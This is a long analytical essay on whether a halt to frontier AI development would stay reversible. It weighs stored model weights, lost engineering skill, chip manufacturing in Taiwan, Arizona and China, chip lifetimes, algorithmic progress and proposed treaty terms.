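Cho and colleagues used records of maths tutoring for young children, each ending with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to work out how the experts were thinking. They then gave different guides to groups of about 90 people who had never tutored maths, and compared the replies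 these people wrote to pupils with the experts' replies. GPT-4o marked the replies out of ten.

| Guide the novices received | Experts' average lead over the novices (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own explanation | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

The guide drawn from the experts' behaviour did best and closed the measured gap. GPT-4o's general knowledge can't explain this, because the guide it wrote without the conversations was no better than the experts' own. So the conversations contained something useful that the experts had not passed on in interviews.

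The better guide's advantage was fairly modest, though. Novices who used it wrote replies that scored higher for caring than those of novices with the experts' guide, but not clearly higher for usefulness. It told them to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, advice an expert could surely have given if asked. Another slight weakness is that GPT-4o marked the replies, although the researchers had experienced tutors rate a sample as a check.

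AI developers would be good subjects for this method because their work leaves such detailed records. A model could study years of changes to a company's code, its training logs and the messages engineers exchanged when something broke. It might then write down habits that the engineers never thought to mention. This is an inference from a study of arithmetic lessons, and nobody seems to have tried the method on the staff of a leading AI company.

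Models can also conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions a company's employees to work out the meaning of an undocumented table of data. It starts with junior staff, follows up the names they mention and criticises its own draft after each conversation. In 864 simulations, with language models playing the employees, it recovered the full description 94.9 percent of the time, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the agent would do with people who are busy or secretive, or who don't realise that what they know is important. It also dealt with facts that somebody could state, which in Collins's terms is relational knowledge.

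### People to direct the agents

A party with a saved model would still need people who could tell the model what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

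Sessions went better when the person understood the task. Novices got a result confirmed by concrete evidence, such as a passed test, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached such a result 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Claude itself judged skill and success from transcripts, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

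Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. If this also held for AI development, anyone restarting it after a halt would need people with a working grasp of the subject more than they would need veterans. Ordinary machine learning would probably continue during the halt and keep producing such people. But the sessions were mostly everyday programming and data work, and deep experience may matter much more for running the largest training jobs.

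Copies of one model are also more likely than a team of people to share the same mistaken ideas. Weapon designers relied on colleagues with different experience to catch their mistakes. Sumner's reviewing copies caught many errors, which shows that a second look helps even when the same model takes it. But if the model misunderstands how large training runs behave, all 64 copies will have the same misunderstanding.

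### Deleted, locked away or out of date

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights binds only Anthropic, and only while the company exists. Few people hold the weights, so Anthropic could delete them if a government or a treaty required it to. A copy taken by a spy or a departing employee would survive, but nobody else could count on having one.

Governments can also cut off access to a model without destroying its weights. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions that Fable, the model used to port Bun to Rust, was unavailable for a time because of American export controls. The weights still existed, but customers who relied on the model couldn't use it. A company that had let its engineers' skills lapse because a model did their work would be in serious trouble if it then lost the model.

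Models also go out of date. GPT-4o's training data stop in September 2023, so on its own it can't describe a chip or training method that appeared later. Its owner could give it the manuals, which models are good at using, but manuals leave out the practical tricks people learn from using the equipment. A strict halt would reduce this problem by slowing work on new training methods. Chips might keep changing, though, and the model would have seen no examples of anyone fixing the new ones.

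### The floor set by published weights

None of the ways of losing a model works well once its developer has published the weights. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are on computers in many countries, and their owners are unknown to the companies. A government can ban possession and close the websites that offer the files, but it can't find out whether somebody still has a hidden copy. Schelling worried that a country could hide a bomb's worth of plutonium in a freezer. A model's weights take up less room and give off no radiation, and anyone with one copy can make a thousand more.

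Published weights therefore limit how much AI capability can be lost. However many engineers retire, anyone with a copy and enough chips can still do whatever the best published model can do. Each better release raises that minimum, and a halt can keep it from rising further but can't lower it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because although a published design is just as hard to withdraw, people must still do all the work of building the weapon.

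The minimum skill that would survive a halt is below the level of the leading companies' best work. The evidence from Bun and from Anthropic's own laboratories concerns models whose weights Anthropic has not released, and a halt that deleted those weights would make their abilities unavailable. But published models can already do some of an AI researcher's job. The open-weight Qwen3.8-Max, for example, reproduced a paper and improved on its method. That work was small in scale, and no one has shown that a published model could guide inexperienced people through a training run on thousands of chips.

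## Chip manufacturing and the hands-on skill behind AI

Large training runs also need thousands of chips, which can't be downloaded. P4, the last premise of the uninvention thesis, is that nothing else supplies the skill people have lost. This premise looks weak for AI software, because files preserve so much of what developers know. But if people forgot how to make advanced chips, the stored software would eventually have nothing suitable to run on. Chipmaking is also the part of AI most like making a nuclear bomb, because people have to work real materials with expensive equipment and often don't discover a mistake until weeks later.

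### What a chip plant does

A chip is a thin piece of silicon carrying billions of tiny switches, with layers of metal wiring above them. A plant builds many identical chips at once on a silicon disc, or wafer, about 30 centimetres across. In simplified form, each layer takes five steps:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. A second machine covers the film with a light-sensitive coating.
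3. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating.
4. A chemical washes away part of the coating, depending on where the light fell.
5. An etching machine removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it.

The plant repeats this for dozens of layers, cleaning and measuring the wafer as it goes. A leading-edge chip takes more than a thousand operations and about three months. The plant then tests the chips and cuts them apart. AI chips also have to go into a package with stacks of fast memory.

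Lithography is the hardest step to copy. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), these machines cost around $250 million each, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons. They make the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focus it with mirrors that take months to produce.

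Yield is the share of chips that work. If each of *n* operations leaves a chip undamaged with probability *q*, the yield is

*Y* = *q*ⁿ

If a chip goes through 1,000 operations and each operation spoils one chip in a thousand, 37 percent of the chips survive. If each spoils one in ten thousand, 90 percent survive. Engineers therefore spend much of their time looking for very rare faults.

Large chips are harder to make than small ones, because each has more room for a flaw. A standard approximation is

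*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of fatal flaws per unit of area. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent, and an AI chip of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45 percent. If the flaws double, the phone chip's yield falls to 82 percent and the AI chip's to 20 percent. (Makers can rescue some large chips by switching off the damaged part.)

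Finding the source of a flaw takes experience, because the flaw may have entered the wafer weeks before anyone noticed it. The cause could be a worn part, a machine that has drifted slightly or an impure chemical. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says high yield requires very skilled engineers and suppliers who can solve problems around the clock. It describes an outage at a gas supplier that sent impure gas into an Arizona plant, which had to scrap millions of dollars' worth of production. The plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the outage may not explain the whole fall.

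Intel long had a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new plant copied an existing one, including details with no known effect. The builders of the TEA laser had similarly copied its short wire without knowing whether it mattered.

### Starting a plant in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, announced its Arizona plant in 2020. The plant is a useful test of how well chipmaking can be copied, because TSMC wanted the copy to succeed, had all the documents, and could buy the same machines and send any staff it chose.

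In April 2021, hundreds of TSMC's young American recruits began arriving in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to spend 12 to 18 months at a working plant, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). They were supposed to take the know-how home.

Even so, the project fell behind. TSMC had hoped to start production by late 2024 (Gordon, 2023), but in July 2023 it delayed the start to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with "the specialized expertise required for equipment installation" (Shilov, 2023). TSMC responded by sending about 500 experienced people from Taiwan, some of them to train local workers (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*). By April 2024 the plant had about 2,200 employees, roughly half of them from Taiwan (Rest of World, quoted in Gruber, 2024).

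The results were good once the experienced people were in place. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the plant's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that engineers in Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process. They also note that Arizona was mostly making chips of about one square centimetre, while a plant in Tainan was making Nvidia's AI chips of nearly eight square centimetres. By the formula above, that difference in size could change the yield by far more than four percentage points.

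*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the first Arizona plant was increasing production and contributing to profits. But its engineers could not move on to the next generation of chips by themselves. *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (Sohail) reports that TSMC has been sending them back to Taiwan in batches to learn the newer processes.

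A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay. Patel and colleagues say American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, and TSMC had a dispute with construction unions. Staff also clashed over management. Among the more than 20 current and former employees who spoke to Rest of World, Americans complained of rigid hierarchies, while Taiwanese veterans thought the Americans lacked dedication.

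Still, TSMC knew better than anyone what its documents contained, and it moved hundreds of people across the Pacific in both directions anyway. This is good evidence for P2, the premise that people pass on tacit knowledge only through shared practice, at least in chipmaking today. It also suggests that teaching the skill takes a few years rather than decades when teachers are available and willing.

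### Copying a machine nobody will sell

China has had to manage without willing teachers. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there, and the United States has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to block such sales. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had been producing EUV light since early that year but had not yet made a working chip.

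Former ASML engineers built it. China had started a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, and even the smallest bonuses for joining were worth between $420,000 and $700,000. The team included recently retired engineers born in China, some of whom worked under false names. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

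The project also has a group of about 100 recent graduates who take apart components from lithography machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk to record how they do it, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. Like the archaeologists who taught themselves to knap flint, the graduates are learning a craft from its products, but they also have colleagues who have seen it practised. Secrecy probably makes this harder, because managers keep teams apart and few people know what the others are doing.

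The optics are the weakest part of the prototype. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, a German company, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The team's veterans came from ASML, so they may have known exactly what the mirrors had to do without knowing how to make them. This is an inference, but it fits the project's uneven progress. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos likewise knew what some parts of the bomb had to do but not how to make them.

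China has a similar problem with an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. It began producing its own advanced version in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese model also relies on lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

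Forecasts for China's EUV machine vary a lot. The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that a Zeiss executive put China about 15 years behind in September 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave a figure of 10 to 15 years in a podcast interview that November, according to the Chinese news report *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (快科技, 2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within a decade.

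These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a prototype that makes a few working chips is much easier to build than a machine that runs reliably in a factory. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines didn't reach the market until 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a new light source that a Chinese start-up demonstrated in October 2026, with an output of just over 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's production machines. ASML and Zeiss also have a reason to describe China as far behind, since doing so makes their remaining sales there look harmless.

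The case supports P2, but it doesn't show how much difference the veterans made, because nobody has tried to build such a machine without veterans. The Chinese team also had parts from older ASML machines, components from Japanese companies and the knowledge that EUV lithography works. A former ASML engineer told Reuters that knowing this meant "they aren't starting from zero". If the prototype makes chips by 2030, copying with experienced people will have been considerably faster than inventing, though still slower than any of the first five bomb programmes.

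Fouquet himself gives some evidence on the other side. American officials have discussed stopping ASML from servicing the DUV machines it has already sold to China. According to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), he argued that the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, so he was defending a large business. But his claim is plausible, since maintaining a machine takes less knowledge than building one, and technicians can learn from the machine itself.

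### If the plants kept running, and if they stopped

Most proposals for a halt to AI development would not stop people from making advanced chips. The plants that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, often by the same process. TSMC's Arizona plant is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). As long as people keep buying new phones, engineers will keep practising nearly all the skills needed to make AI chips. P3, the premise that unpractised skill dies out, would then hardly apply to chipmaking.

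A few specialties might fade. Phone chips are small, so plants that made nothing else would lose practice at getting a decent yield from very large ones. They would also have less reason to package processors with stacks of fast memory. But engineers who were still making small chips every day could probably relearn these things in a year or two. (That figure is a guess.)

If leading-edge production stopped completely for a decade or more, the first three premises could apply to chips much as they do to nuclear weapons. Making the chips takes unwritten skill, and both TSMC and the Shenzhen laboratory had to bring in people who already had it. The Tennessee plant that made Fogbank, the warhead material, lost the process for this one substance in about ten years. A leading chip plant depends on hundreds of suppliers, many of which would close or turn to other work if nobody bought their products.

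Patel and colleagues write that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero "would take decades", but they give no calculation. The estimate could well be too high for a determined government. People would still know that EUV lithography works, and some of the old machines would survive, though they would need spare parts and somebody who could align them. But the Shenzhen team expects to need more than ten years from the start of China's recruitment drive to a working chip, even though ASML and its suppliers are still in business and their retired staff are available to hire. A government starting again after a long stoppage would have neither advantage.

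P4 is weaker, because older kinds of chipmaking would probably continue. Cars and household appliances use chips that don't need EUV machines, and the people who make those chips know a great deal about wafers, gases and etching. They could also produce cruder AI chips. Chinese companies already make some fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and lowers the yield. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar concession about crude bombs. A government that accepted slower chips and could pay for more of them, plus the extra electricity, would need to recover much less lost skill.

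AI models might help too. Chip plants record huge amounts of data from their machines, and a saved model could search decades of these records for the causes of past faults. But a model can't shorten the three months a wafer spends in the plant, or work out by reasoning alone how an impure gas will affect the wafer. No one has tested whether a model could guide inexperienced people through starting up a leading-edge plant.

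The skill could also disappear by accident. More than 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues, and so are 87 percent of TSMC's employees. A war there could destroy the plants and scatter or kill many of the people who know how to run them. The Arizona plant would preserve part of the skill, but it still relies on Asia for many materials and much of its engineering.

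### How long installed chips last

A stop in production would not affect AI immediately, because the chips already in data centres would go on working. There is no long record for the newest chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and the chips' fast memory another 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year:

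(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

Some of these chips probably worked again after a restart or a repair, so the share permanently lost should be lower. If a constant fraction *f* fails permanently each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ. The 3 percent rate in this table is a guess at how low the rate might be with more careful use.

| Permanent failures a year | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
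|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

The table may be too optimistic about the later years, because old equipment tends to fail more often. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019 and had to replace thousands of its 18,688 graphics chips. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, partly because better chips appear so quickly. If nobody made better ones, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones much longer.

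Owners could also run chips more gently, take parts from broken servers or keep a reserve switched off in a warehouse. With such measures, a large stock of chips could probably support serious AI work for ten years and some of it for twenty. By then many of the engineers who knew how to make replacements would have retired. A country that relied on its old chips might therefore need new ones just when the skill to make them had become hard to recover.

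### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on finite physical inputs that few countries can produce. The parties to an agreement can count chips, which they can't do with ideas and have little hope of doing with copies of a file.

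Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this kind of accounting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and how international inspectors then measure it and watch the sites. Baker thinks inspectors could check large stocks of AI chips in a similar way, for roughly the same cost as nuclear inspections or less. They would first need ways to inspect the chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

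Early nuclear inspections concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest system that inspectors adopted afterwards, but the countries using it had already kept accounts of their nuclear material for years. Companies have sold millions of AI chips without any such accounting, so inspectors would be able to locate only some of the chips already in use.

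New production would be easier to watch. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 快科技. Inspectors could track where each one went. Running chips are also harder to hide than plutonium in a freezer, because ten thousand H100s use about seven megawatts before cooling, all of which becomes heat. Stored chips give off no heat, but their owner has to switch them on to use them.

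AI chips don't last nearly as long as fissile material, so a ban on making new ones would gradually reduce the number in use, even if nobody handed any over. A ban on producing more plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, would leave existing stocks almost untouched because plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms.

The biggest difference is that chips have vast civilian uses. Billions of people use products that contain advanced chips, whereas few would notice if the world stopped producing weapon-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero argue that peaceful nuclear work is sharply separated from bomb-making, and that AI has no such separation. They are right that the distinction is clearer for nuclear technology, but they overstate it. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel.

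An agreement could try to control only the large chips made for AI and leave phone chips alone. Inspectors could tell the two apart by their size and memory. But the plants could still switch from one to the other, and their engineers would stay in practice. To make the skill fade, governments would have to stop all leading-edge production. Even the much milder chip shortage of 2021, which lasted months and mostly affected older types of chips, cost the United States about $240 billion, or 1 percent of its GDP, according to a White House estimate that Patel and colleagues cite.

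## How long a halt to AI development would stay reversible

A halt to AI development could be reversed in two ways. The parties could agree that AI has become safe enough and resume together, or one party could break out and resume alone while the others keep to the halt. Governments would want a joint restart to stay easy and a breakout to be slow, but both depend on the same chips, files and skilled people. If engineers lose their skills slowly, both a joint restart and a breakout can happen quickly.

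Nuclear disarmament hardly raises the problem of keeping a halt reversible, because its supporters don't hope to resume building bombs. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary, because a permanent halt would give up the benefits of better systems.

Locks on the chips could in theory keep the joint restart easy and the breakout hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mention chips that would work only while several governments kept approving their licences. The parties could then restart together at once, but none could do so alone. Locks that could withstand a government trying to break them don't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for developing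 them. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.)

### Four cases

Without such locks, what matters is rebuilding time, but the calculation is a little different from the one for the bomb, in which the slowest need sets the pace. AI engineers can't practise on 100,000 chips until they have the chips, and they would be unwise to start a very expensive training run before they had practised. It is therefore safer to add the times together:

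*R* = *C* + *S* + *T*

Here *C* is the time to obtain chips and a data centre, *S* is the time to recover lost skill, and *T* is the time to train the model.

Suppose that when the halt begins, training the next, forbidden model would take 100,000 chips four months. This roughly matches published figures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) says a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer gw, reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. Finke puts the fastest data centre construction so far at about four months and the fastest planned gigawatt site at 12 months.

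In the table, *C* is 12 months if chip plants are still running, which assumes that they could supply enough chips in that time. It is ten years if governments have also dismantled the plants, since Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might then need "a decade or more". The other figures are guesses. Engineers have lost no skill when the halt begins, but after ten years they need a year to recover it. A party that has deleted its old model first spends an extra four months retraining it so that the model can help.

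| What the party still has | Breakout just after the halt begins | Breakout after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and chips | 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Chips but no weights | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Weights but no chips, plants running | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Weights but no chips, plants dismantled | 10 years 4 months | 11 years 4 months |
| Neither, plants dismantled, research restricted | 10 years 8 months | 11 years 8 months |

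All of these figures assume that nobody improves the methods of training during the halt.

A party that keeps its weights and chips could break out of a halt within months. Its old model would also help to build the new one, which a stored warhead can't do. In a November 2026 stock market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this has already happened, based on an investigation by the evaluation group METR, where Cotra works. If so, four months may be too long an estimate of the time needed to break out.

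Deleting the weights would delay a restart less than one might expect, because everyone could still use published models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Finke estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a party that had deleted its best model could fall back on one less than a year behind.

Other governments also couldn't be sure that the party had deleted anything. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many more along the way, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A developer could also secretly extract a copy from its own secured hardware, much more easily than an outside thief could. A cautious government would therefore have to plan as though its rival still had everything.

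Removing chips slows training much more than it slows use, because a finished model needs few chips to run. A party that hid a few dozen chips could therefore keep using its old model throughout the halt, although it couldn't quickly train a better one.

Dismantling the chip plants makes by far the biggest difference in the table. Destroying chips while the plants keep running would delay a restart by a year, and dismantling the plants as well would add about nine more. Much of that extra time would be spent recovering lost skill, since chipmaking depends so heavily on experienced people. AI developers' own forgetting adds only a year in any of these cases. The bomb was similar, since fissile material usually took longer to obtain than lost skill took to recover.

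### When methods improve during a halt

The longer a country goes without making nuclear weapons, the longer it should take to start again. AI development could instead become quicker to restart, because researchers may keep finding methods that need less compute. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every year, it falls to 1/32 after five years, so a run that would have taken 32 months takes one month on the same chips.

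After ten years at that rate, the run that once needed 100,000 chips for four months would need about 100 chips for the same time. A party that had hidden 100 chips wouldn't have to wait for new plants. It also wouldn't need much of the lost skill, because running 100 chips is routine and people would have kept doing it in permitted work. For a party with weights but no plants, the rebuilding time would fall from more than eleven years to about four months.

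Forgetting and progress affect different kinds of knowledge, so they don't simply cancel out. People lose the practical skill of running huge training jobs, but they can usually write down and copy a better method. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. That is probably right for published methods, though a trick that only one company knew could be lost if the company closed.

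Researchers measure this progress by looking for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three earlier estimates, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction per year, which is in the same range. Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

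The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and it depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. In the forum discussion, the paper's author points to several levels where the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. The data omit most closed models because nobody outside the companies has good figures for the models' compute.

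These rates matter a lot for small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. By their figures, 16 H100s could do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take them 2,000 years. The last column shows how long a halt could last before better methods let the same 16 chips produce an equally good model in one year.

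| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Compute needed after 5 years | Halt before 16 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 1/32 | 11 years |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1/243 | 7 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1/100,000 | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 2 months | about 1/780,000,000 | 1.9 years |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as forecasts because they assume a remarkable pace continues for years. But there are recent examples of very large gains. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reported matching a leading open-weight base model with about 50 times less training compute, for around $500,000.

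OpenAI's latest figures also show faster improvement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI may also have used more compute, so this figure doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone, but it gives no sign that progress is levelling off.

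### Whether a ban on research would work

All the measured rates come from years in which companies were buying more chips and looking hard for better methods. A halt that restricted both might slow progress a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most gains work like this, progress in methods depends more on growing compute than on time, and a cap on compute would slow that progress too.

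The same fact would make research harder. A method that saves almost no compute in a small run might save a lot in a large one, and researchers under a strict cap couldn't find out which methods these were. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this slows progress when compute stays fixed, but guesses that the effect is small for today's companies because they probably re-measure their progress every few months. That reasoning hardly applies to a ten-year cap, because researchers could never run the large test while it lasted.

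There are reasons to expect some progress anyway. Progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps that averages don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Existing AI models could also do research, and Barnett thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate the work.

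Barnett also argues that governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. The table supports this, at least for the faster rates. Without such limits, governments would have to keep lowering the amount of compute they allowed until they were trying to monitor ordinary people's computers.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement in November 2025 in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into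 declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The coalition would keep these limits until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

People could go on using existing models, so this is the case in which weights and chips both survive. At the start of the halt, a party in the example above could break out in four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may leave too little time to stop a party that cheats. They accept the risk because they think inspectors could monitor the chips, and because destroying them would deprive the world of a lot of useful AI.

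Forgetting would therefore add little protection to their plan. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy about 400 H100s for a month, so some engineers would stay in practice on jobs of that size. They would probably lose the skill of running jobs a hundred times larger, and their approved methods would become dated. In the example, this makes a breakout after ten years take a year longer, which is useful but doesn't replace inspection.

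Tacit knowledge helps the plan more in another way, because skilled people are easier to watch than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a centre set up in 1994 that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear researchers. Paying AI researchers to do something else would make them less likely to sell their skills abroad, and would also let those skills fade.

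Secret research is the obvious way around a halt. Scher and colleagues think spies would notice a large project, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI undetected. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspection, and that a government which keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may well keep them out of its classified research too. But Barnett thinks the small number of top researchers makes secret research easier to detect, because a government would have trouble recruiting them without anyone noticing they had gone.

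The more serious problem is that the draft may be out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors only had to check that nobody was training new ones. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, that judgment no longer holds, and inspectors would also have to check what people were using existing models for, which Scher and colleagues say would be harder and more invasive.

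### Setting the limit by breakout time

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. In September 2026 one advocate of a pause suggested that governments limit AI in a similar way, so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The margin is wide because nobody can predict AI progress precisely, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one. To get that much time, governments might have to destroy the weights of the newest models, including GPT-6. If somebody later leaked a more efficient method, governments might have to destroy the weights of more models.

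This proposal fits the rebuilding-time model well, because it starts from the warning time that governments want and works back to what they would have to give up. However, it probably relies too much on deletion. In the example, deleting the weights lengthens the breakout time from four months to eight, and the advocate accepts that published models limit how far anyone can be set back.

Limits on chips would have to provide most of the two to three years of breakout time. If 100,000 chips can train a dangerous model in four months, a party with a sixth as many chips needs two years. But if the compute needed falls to a third each year, governments would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year to keep the breakout time at two years. Without an effective ban on research, the limit would soon allow hardly any chips.

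The calculation also requires knowing how far away dangerous AI is. Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time from its centrifuges and stock of uranium because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb takes. Nobody knows how much more training would make GPT-6 gravely dangerous, so a government could report a breakout time of two years in good faith and be badly wrong.

### Deciding when to resume

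Finke is more concerned with how the parties would end a halt together. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specifies how to tell when it has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their provisions for ending mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

A good condition for resuming AI development is hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. The parties could instead wait for progress in safety research, which is closer to what they care about, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. They could also wait for a period without AI accidents, but a group that wanted the halt to continue could cause one. A good safety record with the models permitted during the halt would also be weak evidence about more powerful ones.

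Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

A five-year halt is short compared with a career, so nearly all the people who had trained the last models would still be available. That makes a joint restart easy, but it also means the parties couldn't count on lost expertise to slow down anyone who cheated.

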